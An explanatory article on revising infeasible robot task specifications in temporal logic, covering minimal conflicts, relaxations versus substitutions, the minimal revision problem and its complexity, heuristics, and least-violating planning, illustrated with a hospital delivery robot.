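# Revising an infeasible robot task as little as possible

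## What it means to revise an infeasible robot task

Specification revision is a problem in robot planning. It arises when a person gives a robot a task and a planning program finds that the robot cannot carry it out under all the stated conditions. A person or a program must then change the task before the robot can start. The usual aim is to change it as little as possible, for example by extending a deadline, widening a target region or dropping one errand. Research on the problem in this form dates from 2011 and comes mostly from the branch of robotics that writes tasks as logical formulas. Since 2025, some systems have let a language model choose the change.

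The task is written in formulas so that the planner can guarantee its result. A *specification* is the full formal statement of what the robot must achieve and avoid. Given a specification and a model of the robot and its surroundings, the planner returns either a behaviour that provably satisfies the whole specification or nothing. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, complained that the methods of the time gave a user whose task failed neither a reason nor an alternative. Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile (2021), in *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications*, describe a robot that must collect data from two regions and upload it at one station, then collect data from a third region and upload that at another station. If something blocks the way to the last station, the whole specification is infeasible,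 and a strict planner leaves the robot idle although it could fetch most of the data.

### From a task to a formula

The older of the two common languages is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes order and repetition. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, statements such as "the robot is in the lab" that are true or false at any given moment. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a tutorial, show how a few operators turn these into tasks:

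- *always* φ, written G φ: φ holds at every moment from now on.
- *eventually* φ, written F φ: φ holds at some moment, now or later.
- φ *until* ψ, written φ U ψ: ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before it.

The operators can be nested. "Always eventually φ" makes the robot return to φ again and again, which suits a patrol. "Not φ until ψ" makes the robot satisfy ψ before φ.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical thresholds to the basic statements and time windows to the operators. A basic statement compares a measured quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a threshold, such as half a metre. With time in minutes, F[0,10] φ means that φ holds at some moment within the next 10 minutes, and G[0,10] φ means that φ holds throughout those 10 minutes.

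Hospitals are a familiar setting for this work. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) uses a hospital assistant to illustrate a system that explains in English why it cannot do what a user asks. Suppose a hospital robot must deliver medicine to ward A and then linen to ward B, both within 10 minutes, and must never enter corridor C, where the floor is wet. The robot takes 4 minutes to get from its base to A, and then either 4 minutes to reach B through C or 9 minutes to go around it. Going directly from the base to B takes 12 minutes if the robot avoids C. A desk D, near B, is 5 minutes from A by a route that avoids C.

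Write *a* for "the medicine is at A", *b* for "the linen is at B" and *c* for "the robot is in C". The task becomes

(¬b U[0,10] a) ∧ F[0,10] b ∧ G ¬c

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words: the medicine arrives within 10 minutes and no linen reaches B before it does, the linen arrives within 10 minutes, and the robot is never in C.

Moving the negation in such a formula changes its meaning. G ¬c requires the robot to always stay out of the corridor, while ¬G c only requires it to be somewhere else at least once. Tumova and colleagues give the weaker form, presumably a misprint, in their example of a robot that has to avoid an epoxy floor.

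### Three ways for a task to fail

To test whether a task is feasible on a simple map, the planner translates the task's LTL formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records how much of the task the robot has completed. It combines this automaton with the map, so that each combined state holds both the robot's place and its progress. It then searches the combined graph for a path that leads to a loop through an accepting state, and reads the robot's actions off that path. If no such path exists, no plan exists for that model. Other planners sample possible motions or solve an optimisation problem, and some of these can miss a plan that exists. An overcautious model can also rule out a plan that would work. Before anyone gives up a goal, it is worth knowing whether the software has shown that no plan exists or has only failed to find one.

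A task may have no plan because its formula contradicts itself. *Fast LTL Satisfiability Checking by SAT Solvers* (2014) gives the example of requiring both *eventually* a and *always not* a. No robot in any building can satisfy both, so whoever wrote the formula made a mistake.

More often the formula is consistent, but this robot cannot satisfy it in this place. Kim and colleagues give an example in which object 2 should be in location 3 after object 1 is there, and object 1 must stay out of location 3 until object 2 is in it. These requirements look contradictory, but both could be met if the objects arrived at the same instant. This robot cannot do that because it moves one object at a time. In another of their examples, the user could not see the problem even on a map. A fast robot tracks its planned path only roughly, so the planner enlarges the areas to avoid and shrinks the areas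 to visit, which closes a passage that is open on the floor plan. The hospital task is also infeasible because of the robot's limits. Medicine and then linen, by the dry route, takes 4 + 9 = 13 minutes, and a quicker robot could do it.

A third kind of failure depends on how the environment behaves. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) describe a robot that must reach a goal at the far end of a row of rooms, must not enter one of those rooms while it senses a person, and must keep its camera on. If it always senses a person, it can move among the near rooms forever without breaking a rule, but it never reaches the goal. They call such a specification "unrealizable" because at least one permitted environment can prevent the robot from completing the task, and they reserve "unsatisfiable" for tasks that fail in every environment. Their "unsatisfiable" therefore covers both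 the self-contradictory formula and the patrol of a building whose rooms do not connect.

Failures of this last kind have their own remedy, which is to assume more about the environment. The specification has the form "if the environment behaves like this, the robot will do that", and Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that one can either weaken the guarantee about the robot or tighten the assumptions about the environment. Adding the assumption that people eventually move on would make the specification feasible for the robot with the camera. A person who stays put would still block the way, but the robot's failure would no longer violate the specification.

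### What has to give way

Most specifications are long, and usually only part of one makes the task infeasible. The hospital robot has four constraints: deliver medicine to A first, deliver linen to B, meet the 10-minute deadline, and stay out of C. Even if the robot skips the medicine and heads straight for B, going around C, it needs 12 minutes. The other three constraints therefore conflict with each other, and dropping any one of them makes the rest of the task possible.

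A set like this is a *minimal conflict*. Its constraints cannot all hold together, but removing any one of them lets the rest hold. It is also called a minimal unsatisfiable subset, an unsatisfiable core or, in optimisation, an irreducible infeasible subsystem. Its counterpart is the *minimal correction set*, a set of constraints that makes the whole task feasible when all of them are removed, but not if any one is kept. *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* defines both for constraints of any type, so the ideas carry over from circuits and software to robots.

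Every correction set must contain at least one member of every conflict, because any conflict it missed would remain in the specification and keep the task infeasible. Conversely, removing at least one member of every conflict makes the task feasible, because a finite set of constraints with no conflict inside it is feasible. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proved a theorem of this form about faulty machines, where the constraints are assumptions that each component works. In one of his examples, an adding circuit with five gates gives wrong outputs. Three diagnoses fit, one in which a particular gate has failed and two in which a particular pair of gates has failed.

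The hospital task has a single minimal conflict, so its minimal correction sets are just {linen to B}, {deadline} and {avoid C}. If nobody at ward A could sign for the medicine, that delivery would be impossible on its own, which would be a second conflict. A later deadline would then no longer be enough, because every repair would have to give up the medicine *and* one of the other three constraints. Liffiton and Sakallah compare a program that stops after finding one conflict to someone who blames a leaking sieve on one hole, since resolving that conflict may not make the task feasible.

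Which requirements count as a conflict also depends on how finely the specification is divided. In the formula above, the linen and its deadline share one clause, F[0,10] b. Software that can only keep or delete whole clauses will find the conflict {linen within 10 minutes, avoid C}, but it cannot produce a revision that delivers the linen a little late. Coarse divisions can also cause software to report requirements that play no part in the conflict. An earlier tool, run on the robot with the camera, reported the goal and the entire block of movement rules, including the part about the camera. This problem led Raman and Kress-Gazit to look for minimal conflicts.

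### Four repairs, and two kinds of change

The crudest way to revise a task is to delete a constraint. The deadline doesn't have to be deleted, because extending it by 3 minutes is enough. In optimisation, a *slack variable*, a non-negative number added to the constraint, measures such an extension. A revision can also move a goal to another location. For the hospital robot, any one of four changes makes the task feasible.

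| Change | What the robot then does | Finish | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 more minutes for the linen | A, then B around C | 13 min | relaxation |
| No linen | A only | 4 min | relaxation |
| Permission to cross C | A, then B through C | 8 min | relaxation |
| Linen to desk D instead of B | A, then D | 9 min | substitution |

A specification φ′ is a *relaxation* of φ if every behaviour that satisfies φ also satisfies φ′. In symbols, L(φ) ⊆ L(φ′), where L(φ) is the set of all behaviours that satisfy φ. For example, a robot that brings the linen in 9 minutes has also brought it within 13. Moving the delivery from B to D is not a relaxation, because a robot that took the linen to B would satisfy the original request but violate the new one. The move is a *substitution*, which is neither weaker nor stronger than the request it replaces.

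A relaxation cannot create a new conflict, because it rules out no behaviour that was allowed before, but a substitution adds a requirement as well as removing one, so the planner has to check the new goal too. Desk D passes this check, at 4 + 5 = 9 minutes. If it had been 7 minutes from A, the revised task would also have been infeasible.

A halfway form is "linen to B or to D". It is a relaxation because delivery to B still counts, but the robot would still drive to D. Kim and colleagues considered changes of this type and excluded them. Their relaxations may only delete conditions from the specification automaton, because they assume a user would rather see a requirement dropped than a new one added. That assumption is debatable, since a nurse who can collect the linen from a nearby desk may well prefer that to no linen.

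Authors use the terms differently. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) uses "relaxation" to mean replacing goals as well as removing them. Kim and colleagues use "substitution" to mean deleting a condition, which is close to the opposite of the word's everyday meaning.

### Safety rules and hard constraints

A relaxation can be less mild than the word suggests. Under the inclusion test, permission to cross a wet corridor counts as a relaxation just as 3 extra minutes does, while the substitution, which sends the linen to D, leaves the corridor rule unchanged. Inclusion keeps the old behaviours permissible, but it doesn't preserve what people could infer from the old specification, such as that the robot would never be in C.

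A *safety rule* is a requirement whose purpose is to prevent harm. A *hard constraint* is a requirement that the software may not revise, and a *soft constraint* is one that it may revise for a penalty. "Safety" describes why people want a rule, while "hard" and "soft" are settings in a program, so a safety rule is not automatically a hard constraint. Kamale and colleagues state the standard problem with hard and soft constraints in terms of two automata: find a path that satisfies the hard one and, if possible, the soft one too. Whoever sets up the problem decides which requirement goes into which automaton.

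The technical vocabulary makes the confusion worse. In temporal logic, a "safety" formula is roughly one that must hold at every step, whatever it is about. Raman and Kress-Gazit's safety formulas include both an instruction to keep the camera on and an instruction to stay out of a room with a person nearby. Conversely, if the linen were dressings for a bleeding patient, the 10-minute deadline would be a safety rule in the ordinary sense, even though it is written with "eventually".

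Rules about harm are sometimes treated as soft constraints. Kamale and colleagues cite work on self-driving cars that finds the route that least violates the rules of the road, with the rules ranked by priority. In the method of Kim and colleagues, each condition deleted from a transition of the automaton counts as one change, whether the condition is "be in this region" or "stay out of this region". Neither design is careless in itself. A car that may never cross a solid line, for example, cannot get round a parked lorry. But a person who writes "never enter C" may intend a stricter rule than the program enforces.

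Marking constraints as hard leaves fewer permitted repairs. If the corridor rule is hard, three of the four repairs remain. If the deadline is hard as well, the robot can only skip the linen or take it to D. If delivering linen to B is also hard, none of the conflicting constraints can be revised, and the correct output is a refusal. A very large penalty for crossing C would not have the same effect as a hard rule, because a planner that minimises total penalty will accept any finite penalty when no option has a smaller one.

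### Why "smallest" needs prices

A natural rule for the software is to pick the smallest of the four changes, but which one is smallest depends on how size is measured. Counting altered constraints doesn't separate them, because each change alters one. Set inclusion gives a partial ranking. Extending the linen deadline to 13 minutes is a strictly smaller relaxation than dropping the linen delivery, because every behaviour that brings the linen within 13 minutes also satisfies the specification that doesn't ask for linen. The nurse may still disagree if someone else needs the robot at minute 10. Inclusion can't be used to rank the extension against permission to cross C, because each permits behaviours that the other forbids. Ranking by finishing time gives the uncomfortable result that crossing C is the fastest, by 5 minutes, of the repairs that get both loads to the right wards.

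The word "minimal" also has two meanings. It may describe a revision in which no change can be undone without making the task infeasible again, or the revision with the smallest total change. Liffiton and Sakallah's worked example, a formula with six clauses, has five minimal correction sets. One contains a single clause, and the other four contain three each, so all five are minimal in the first sense but only one is in the second. Kim and colleagues found the same difference with automata, where two relaxations can both be minimal by inclusion although one alters a single transition and the other alters two. They therefore looked for the relaxation with the fewest deletions, a problem they proved to be NP-complete.

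One revision of the hospital robot's task drops the medicine delivery and allows 2 extra minutes, so that the robot can drive straight to B in 12 minutes. Neither change works without the other, so the pair is irreducible, although 3 extra minutes alone would have kept both deliveries. Whether the pair is also the minimal revision depends on the penalty for each change. At 5 points per extra minute and 20 for dropping the medicine, the pair totals 30 points and the 3-minute extension totals 15. If the penalty for dropping the medicine is 4 points, the pair totals 14 and becomes the minimal revision. No hospital would deliberately set that penalty so low, but an algorithm that minimises the total would still choose the pair.

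In most systems, the user sets the penalties. In the 2025 paper by Kamale and colleagues, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The user will accept bread from a bakery at a penalty of 5, ice cream from a nearby shop at a penalty of 7, or no ice cream at a penalty of 12. The planner multiplies the penalty by a weight λ, which somebody also has to choose, and adds the result to the length of the route. Going to the shop is therefore better than giving up the ice cream only if it lengthens the route by less than 5λ.

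## The first algorithms for revising a task formula, 2010 to 2015

In 2010, a planner that found no plan usually reported only that it had failed. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), who wrote *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, encountered this problem on a household-robot project where sensors often malfunctioned. When the vision system missed an object on a table, the planner could find no plan for a command that depended on that object. The researchers wanted the robot to tell its user what was wrong, and they knew of no earlier work in AI planning on explaining why a goal cannot be reached.

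### Changing the world instead of the task

One can make an unsolvable planning problem solvable by changing the goal, the starting situation or the list of actions the robot can take. Göbelbecker and colleagues do not change the goal, since ignoring part of it would hardly count as an explanation, or the actions, since there are far too many possible changes. They define an *excuse* as a change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible. For example, the robot could tidy the kitchen table if the kitchen door were unlocked. The change may add objects, such as a spare key, but it may not alter any fact that could itself bring about the goal. Without that restriction, the easiest excuse would be to change the starting situation so that the table was already tidy.

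In their main example, a robot stands in a room with two locked doors and has to get through door 1. The key to door 1 lies behind door 2, and the key to door 2 lies behind door 1. They grade excuses in three steps. An *acceptable* excuse contains nothing superfluous, so moving both keys into the robot's room is not acceptable, because moving either one would be enough. A *good* excuse is one that no other excuse explains better. "Door 1 is locked" is a weak excuse, since the robot could unlock the door if it had the key. Some explanations are circular, as in the song *There's a Hole in the Bucket*, and they accept those as good. A *perfect* excuse is the good excuse with the lowest cost, and somebody has to assign the costs.

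They find excuses with an ordinary planner. They add artificial actions that change the starting situation, allow these only before the first real action, and give them such high costs that the planner uses them as sparingly as it can. They tested this on competition problems from which they had deleted facts at random. A quick search that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost excuse found most excuses within seconds, except in a warehouse domain. An exact search, which does guarantee it, often hit its limits of 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. On one logistics problem, the quick search found an excuse of cost 5.5 in under a second, while the exact search took 29 minutes to find one of cost 4.5.

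An excuse leaves the specification unchanged, which suits a user who can unlock the door but is less helpful when nobody can change the facts. The method does not handle deadlines, but a similar excuse for the hospital robot would be that it could have reached B by the dry route in 9 minutes if it had started at ward A. A nurse can do little with that information. Kim and colleagues assume instead that the robot and its surroundings are fixed and only the task can change.

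### From a formula to a graph

Georgios Fainekos had posed that problem for LTL in 2011, in *Revising temporal logic specifications for motion planning*. When planning fails, his framework shows the user why no behaviour satisfies the specification and how to modify it so that one does. Raman and Kress-Gazit summarise its two methods. If the task mentions places the robot cannot reach, the program removes every demand to be there from the formula. If the requirements are inconsistent, it combines the task and map into one graph and adds transitions that the task had forbidden, until the goal becomes reachable. The first method easily gives a minimal revision, but the second does not guarantee one. Fainekos, Kim and Sankaranarayanan therefore assumed that the robot can reach every state in its model and worked on the second case, which they called the *minimal revision problem*, in two conference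 papers in 2012 and the longer article of 2014.

The problem has two inputs, a robot model T and a specification automaton B. T is a finite graph whose states are usually places. It has an arrow from q to q′ if the robot can move from q to q′ in one step, and each state q has a label h(q), the set of atomic propositions true there. The states of B record progress on the task, and each transition of B has a condition built from *literals*, where a literal is an atomic proposition or its negation.

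Their product, T × B, has a state (q, s) for each robot state q and progress state s. It has a transition from (q, s) to (q′, s′) if the robot can move from q to q′ and the label h(q′) meets the condition on the transition from s to s′. As before, a plan is a path that reaches an accepting state and can loop back to it.

In this version of the hospital example, builders have closed every route to ward B except the one through corridor C. The map is now a line, base – A – C – B, and the robot may also wait where it is. The deadline is left out because LTL has no clock, and arriving at a ward counts as delivering there. An automaton for the task needs three states: 0 at the start, 1 after the medicine is delivered, and 2, the accepting state, after the linen is delivered.

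| Transition | Condition | Stage of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | ¬b ∧ ¬c | medicine not yet delivered |
| 0 → 1 | a ∧ ¬c | medicine arrives at A |
| 1 → 1 | ¬c | linen still on board |
| 1 → 2 | b ∧ ¬c | linen arrives at B |
| 2 → 2 | ¬c | both delivered |

The product has 4 × 3 = 12 states. The robot can drive from the base to A, which takes the task from 0 to 1. But every route from A to B passes through C, and every condition contains ¬c, so the robot can never reach a product state in which the task is at 2.

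Kim and colleagues define a relaxation as a revision that deletes literals from these conditions. The revised automaton must have the same states, initial state and accepting states as the original, with transitions between the same pairs of states. They fixed the states so that every permitted revision would correspond to a path in a single graph, which the program builds once. If revisions could add or remove states, the graph would have to change during the search. They also wanted to stay close to what the user had asked for. The method can never propose taking the linen to desk D, because deleting literals cannot produce a new destination.

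The *distance* of a revision is the number of literals deleted, counted separately for each transition, and the minimal revision is the feasible one with the smallest distance. To find it, the program extends the product with the moves that the conditions block, and labels each blocked move with the literals whose deletion would allow it. It scores each path by the number of different deletions along it, so deleting the same literal from the same transition counts only once, even if the path uses that transition repeatedly.

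Deleting single literals can save the rest of a sub-task when part of it is impossible. Kim (2019), in *Mission and Motion Planning for Multi-robot Systems in Constrained Environments*, contrasts this with planners that abandon the whole sub-task. His thesis also extends the problem to maps on which each move has a weight, such as travel time.

### Entering the corridor costs the same as skipping the linen

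The hospital task now has exactly two minimal revisions. The program can delete ¬c from 1 → 1, which lets the robot drive through the wet corridor with the linen, or delete b from 1 → 2, which lets the task count as finished while the robot is still at ward A. Both revisions have distance 1 because each deletes one literal, and the distance counts "visit" and "avoid" literals equally.

When two accepting states of the product yield equally small revisions, the published algorithm keeps the one it examines later. Whether this robot enters the corridor would therefore depend on the order in which the program lists its states, which is unacceptable because ¬c is a safety rule here and not a matter of convenience.

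Counting deletions by transition has odd effects of its own. Once ¬c is gone from 1 → 1, the robot may cross C any number of times with the linen on board without another deletion. But if it must also return to its base at the end, it has to cross C again after the delivery, at a later stage of the task, which requires a second deletion. Skipping the linen then becomes the only minimal revision, even though the user's views on wet floors and linen are the same. In a 2014 follow-up, Kim and Fainekos let users attach preference levels to literals, so a user can rank keeping the prohibition above keeping the delivery.

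### Why the minimum is hard to find

The problem is difficult because removing one literal from one transition of the automaton can open moves all over the map. A route that needs many deletions at first may therefore need no more later. If each blocked move needed its own deletion, one could give open moves a weight of 0 and blocked moves a weight of 1, then run Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes in a network.

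Kim and colleagues isolate this difficulty to prove that the problem is NP-complete. They consider a graph with no path from a source to a sink, and a list of missing edges sorted into groups. Adding one edge of a group requires adding the whole group. The problem is to decide whether one can connect the source to the sink without exceeding a given total weight. A computer can check a proposed selection quickly, so the problem is in the class NP. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they translate 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into it. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true.

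The translation gives each variable a fork with two branches, one for "true" and one for "false". The forks are in a row, followed by a row of gates, one for each clause. Each gate has three parallel branches, one for each alternative in the clause. Every branch of a fork or gate is missing an edge. The group for "x₁ is true" contains the missing edge of the "true" branch at the fork for x₁, with weight 1, and the missing edge of the matching branch at each gate where x₁ would satisfy the clause, with weight 0. The group for "x₁ is false" works the same way.

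With n variables, a weight limit of n allows exactly one branch at each fork. A path through the forks therefore assigns a value to each variable, and it continues through every gate only if those values satisfy every clause. A fast exact method for this problem would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no such method is known.

Changing the robot's actions, which Göbelbecker and colleagues set aside, can be even harder. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher (2026) ask whether at most k repairs can make a planning model satisfy given temporal formulas about sequences of actions. Each repair adds or removes one fact in an action's preconditions or effects.

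- If the repaired model must allow some plan that follows a given pattern, and the pattern limits the plan's length, the problem is NP-complete.
- If every sequence of limited length that fits the pattern must work, or none may, the problem moves up to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Checking a proposed repair then means ruling out a possibly exponential number of counterexamples.
- If *all* plans must follow the pattern, the problem is PSPACE-complete in every version they study. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after a very long time.

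The proof for the last case sets k to 0, so the hardness comes from checking that no plan breaks the rule rather than from making repairs. Similarly, Göbelbecker and colleagues proved that finding an excuse is as hard as planning itself if the excuse may add only a limited number of new objects. If the number is unlimited and the planning language has variables, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an excuse exists.

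Different inputs explain part of the gap between these results and those of Kim and colleagues. Their program receives the map as an explicit graph, while a planning model is a compact description in which a few dozen facts can represent billions of states.

### A heuristic based on Dijkstra's algorithm

Since exact search is slow, Kim and colleagues adapted Dijkstra's algorithm to carry sets of deletions in place of distances. It works as follows:

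1. Give the starting node an empty set of deletions, and treat all other nodes as not yet reachable.
2. Pick the unvisited node with the smallest set.
3. For each neighbour, combine that node's set with the deletions needed for the move. If the result is smaller than the set the neighbour already has, store it there instead.
4. Repeat until no reachable node is left.

The first run finds a path to each accepting state. A second run from each of these states looks for a loop back to it, and deletions already made on the path there are not counted again. The algorithm returns the smallest total. If any relaxation of the permitted type makes the task feasible, the algorithm always finds one, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

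The algorithm may miss the smallest set of deletions because it stores only one set per node. Kim and colleagues show this on a graph of six nodes. Two routes lead to the fourth node, one needing deletions 1 and 2 and the other 1 and 3. The sets are equally large, so the algorithm keeps the one it found first, {1, 2}. But the rest of the way to the goal needs deletions 3 and 4, so the algorithm ends up with four deletions, although the other route needs only three (1, 3 and 4).

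The error can be arbitrarily large, because the algorithm compares only the number of literals deleted so far. In a second example from the same article, one pair of deletions would open the way through every junction, while each junction also has its own single deletion that opens only that junction. The algorithm takes the single deletion each time, so after m junctions it has deleted m + 1 literals, when 3 would have been enough.

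For planar graphs without cycles in which all paths merge at the same node, the algorithm's result is guaranteed to be at most twice the optimum. In the proof, two routes separate once and then rejoin. At the point where they rejoin, the algorithm's set is no larger than the optimal route's set, and both routes need the same deletions afterwards. Those later deletions are part of the optimal revision, so adding them to the algorithm's set gives at most twice the optimal total. The guarantee does not cover the season-ticket graph, because its routes separate and rejoin at every junction.

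### How well it did

Kim and colleagues compared the heuristic with brute-force search, which tries combinations of deletions until one works. They used 200 random problems at each of six sizes and allowed brute force eight hours per problem. The table covers four of the sizes, and its last column gives the largest ratio of the heuristic's revision to the true minimum.

| Nodes | Brute force finished | Its mean time | Heuristic's mean time | Worst ratio |
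|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 of 200 | 0.1 s | 0.06 s | 1.33 |
| 100 | 198 of 200 | 510 s | 0.08 s | 1.13 |
| 324 | 158 of 200 | 993 s | 0.67 s | 1.2 |
| 529 | 137 of 200 | 2,154 s | 1.88 s | 1 |

Brute force finished 1,007 of the 1,200 problems across all six sizes, and the heuristic found a minimal revision for nearly all of those. The reported averages imply that it failed to find a minimal one once at 9 nodes and once at 100, and the ratio of 1.2 means that it also failed at least once at 324 nodes.

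That is a very good record, but it covers only the problems that brute force could finish, which tend to need few deletions. At 529 nodes, the largest revision brute force found had 5 literals, while the heuristic's largest had 30, on a problem whose optimum is unknown. Random graphs are also unlikely to contain traps like the season-ticket example, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

In a separate scaling test, their Python prototype solved nine of ten problems with 10,000 nodes, in 76 seconds on average. With about 60,000 nodes, it solved two of ten, and those took almost two hours each.

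Realistic tasks reach such sizes quickly. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a single robot collects data at three places in a fixed order and uploads it at two others, on a small road network with some forbidden turns. The product has 36,824 states and 350,114 transitions, and the heuristic took 15.5 minutes. The revision it found deletes g₃, the proposition for the third collection point. But the formula mentions g₃ many times, and the output did not show which mention to delete. Kim and colleagues had to modify the tool that translates formulas into automata so that it numbered every occurrence. The deleted literal came from two clauses, one about the order of collection and one about collecting again after each upload. A user would have to understand both clauses to know what the robot was now allowed to do.

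### The two-object example

The smallest of their examples, the one with two objects that cannot move at the same instant, shows how far a minimal revision can stray from the purpose of a task. Each object can be in location 1, 2 or 3, and the robot moves it one location at a time. Write x₁ for "object 1 is in location 3" and x₂ for "object 2 is in location 3". The task is

F(x₁ ∧ F x₂) ∧ G(¬x₁ U x₂)

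The first part is meant to bring object 1 there before object 2, and the second is meant to bring object 2 there first. The robot model has 9 states and the automaton has 4, so their product has 36 states. The product has 240 transitions. Kim and colleagues report that no accepting state is reachable.

The heuristic took 0.038 seconds and deleted x₁ from the condition x₁ ∧ x₂ on one transition of the automaton. Object 1 then stays where it is, while the robot moves object 2 back and forth between locations 2 and 3 forever. Kim and colleagues had suggested that the first requirement might serve to stack object 2 on object 1. If so, deleting that one literal defeats the purpose of the task, and someone who wanted the stack would rather have given up the second requirement.

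The example is also flawed, because the formulas as printed allow a plan. The robot can take object 2 to location 3 and then bring object 1 there. Object 1 is never in location 3 without object 2, which satisfies the second part. Once both objects are there, the first part also holds, because "eventually" includes the present moment. The task is infeasible only on a stricter reading, in which the robot may not set down object 2 before object 1. The automaton presumably encoded something closer to that reading than the formula does. Such an error matters for revision, because a program that relaxes a wrongly translated task may give up something the robot could have done.

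### Explaining the failure and leaving the fix to the user

Raman, Kress-Gazit and their co-workers addressed only the first of Fainekos's two questions. Their software identifies the requirements that cause the failure and leaves the user to rewrite them. It also handles *reactive* tasks, in which the robot must respond to what it senses, whereas the robot in the work of Kim and colleagues moves through a fixed map.

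A specification has assumptions φₑ about the environment and requirements φₛ on the robot. Raman and Kress-Gazit define a minimal *unsynthesizable core* as a part of φₛ that no controller can guarantee under φₑ, although a controller exists for every smaller part of it under the same assumptions. They look for any minimal core rather than the one with the fewest requirements, because they knew of no practical algorithm for finding the latter.

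They find cores in two ways. The first translates the task into a large formula in ordinary propositional logic and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether such a formula can be true. If the formula cannot be true, the solver returns a small set of contradictory clauses, which the software traces back to the original requirements. The second repeatedly tests whether a controller exists for part of the task, to discard the requirements that don't contribute to the failure.

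The analysis also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In *deadlock*, the robot reaches a state in which every possible move breaks a rule. In *livelock*, it can keep moving forever without breaking a rule but never reaches its goal, like the robot with the camera that always senses a person. If the environment causes the failure, software can construct a *counterstrategy*, a set of moves the environment can use to keep the robot from succeeding. One earlier tool let users play the robot's part against the counterstrategy to find out why they always lost.

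A core is still a set of logical formulas, which most people who work in a hospital cannot read. The "Sorry Dave" system of Raman and colleagues accepts a task in English and either produces a controller that provably carries it out or tells the user, in English, what makes it impossible. The user can then change the request. To give this explanation, the system has to track which words each piece of logic came from. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (2014), a later article from the same group, describes the data structure that records this.

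In the article's user study, participants gave instructions to a simulated search-and-rescue robot, but the study tested how well the system understood English. The group demonstrates the feedback on impossible tasks only with the hospital example, which does not show whether people who receive an explanation end up with a better task than people who receive a finished revision.

For the hospital robot with the closed routes, the core consists of two requirements, bringing the linen to B and staying out of C. A nurse who sees both can immediately decide which matters more, or think of desk D. But a core describes only one conflict, so a nurse whose task has three may have to revise and resubmit it three times, whereas the revision algorithm resolves all three in one run.

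## Priorities and stated preferences over what may give way, 2013 to 2025

For the hospital robot, entering the wet corridor and skipping the linen tied on the number of deletions. From 2013, several groups broke such ties by giving each requirement a rank or a penalty. Most of them also stopped editing the formula and used *least-violating planning*, in which the robot may violate parts of the user's specification and the planner looks for the behaviour that violates it least. Users can then derive a revised specification from that behaviour if they want one.

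### Rewards for the goals the robot meets

In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) start from a list of LTL formulas, each with a reward. The planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward from the formulas it satisfies. That plan may satisfy only some of the formulas, forgoing the rewards for the rest.

The example is a military rescue. Enemy units guard three captives, two drones can attack the guards, and a ground vehicle can fetch the captives once the guards are cleared. A plan earns 10 points for each captive rescued, 10 for each of two pick-up order rules it follows, and 1 for each vehicle that gets home. No plan can rescue both the first and the second captive. The program found a plan worth 32 points, which fits two rescues, one order rule and two surviving vehicles. The plan sacrificed a drone because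 losing even all three vehicles would forfeit only 3 points, less than the 10 for one captive. If rescuing a captive meant losing twelve vehicles, leaving the captive behind would score higher.

Tůmová and colleagues avoid trying every subset of the formulas, which can take 2ⁿ searches for n formulas, by building one automaton in layers. Each formula has its own layer. A run earns the formula's reward by entering that layer and can leave only by doing what the formula requires. It may skip layers, and it finishes each lap in an extra layer that holds the accepting states. The reward collected on a lap is therefore the sum of the rewards of the formulas the run satisfies. The program combines this automaton with the map and looks for a reachable loop with the highest total reward. The search takes little more than linear time in the size of the combined graph, although that graph can grow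 exponentially with the length of the formulas.

A formula in this scheme is either satisfied or not, so a car that leaves its lane for a second loses the same reward as one that never returns. Moving back into the lane after passing a parked lorry therefore earns no reward.

### Charging for each second of violation

Traffic rules need a finer measure, so Tůmová's thesis, *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (2013), treats missions and safety rules separately. It assigns rewards to missions and a penalty to every step that violates a safety rule.

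Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, call the second quantity the *level of unsafety*. To compute it for one rule, take the record of a trip and cut out moments until the rest obeys the rule. The level is the smallest total duration one has to cut, multiplied by the rule's weight. Eight seconds in the oncoming lane, at a weight of 1, give a level of 8. The planner minimises it as follows:

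1. It takes the automaton for each rule and adds every missing transition, at a price equal to the rule's weight. The original transitions stay free. The automaton now accepts every trip, and its cheapest run over a trip costs exactly the level of unsafety.
2. It merges these automata into one, whose transitions carry a list of prices with one entry for each rank of rules.
3. It combines the result with the map and multiplies the prices by the duration of each move.
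4. It finds the path to the goal with the smallest list, comparing the highest rank first. Among equally good paths, it takes the fastest.

This is an ordinary shortest-path problem because a violation counts every time it occurs, so the weight of a path is the sum of the weights of its moves. In the minimal revision problem of Kim and colleagues, a repeated violation counts only once. For a wet corridor, counting every crossing is probably also closer to what people care about, since ten crossings bring more risk than one.

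*Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) solved the problem on a fixed map. Reyes Castro and colleagues extended it to a car with a limited turning circle. Their program builds the map as it searches. It samples random positions, connects them to their neighbours, and reroutes older connections when a new position offers a better path. As the number of samples grows, the result converges to the optimum with probability one. If the program stops early, the car may break more rules than necessary.

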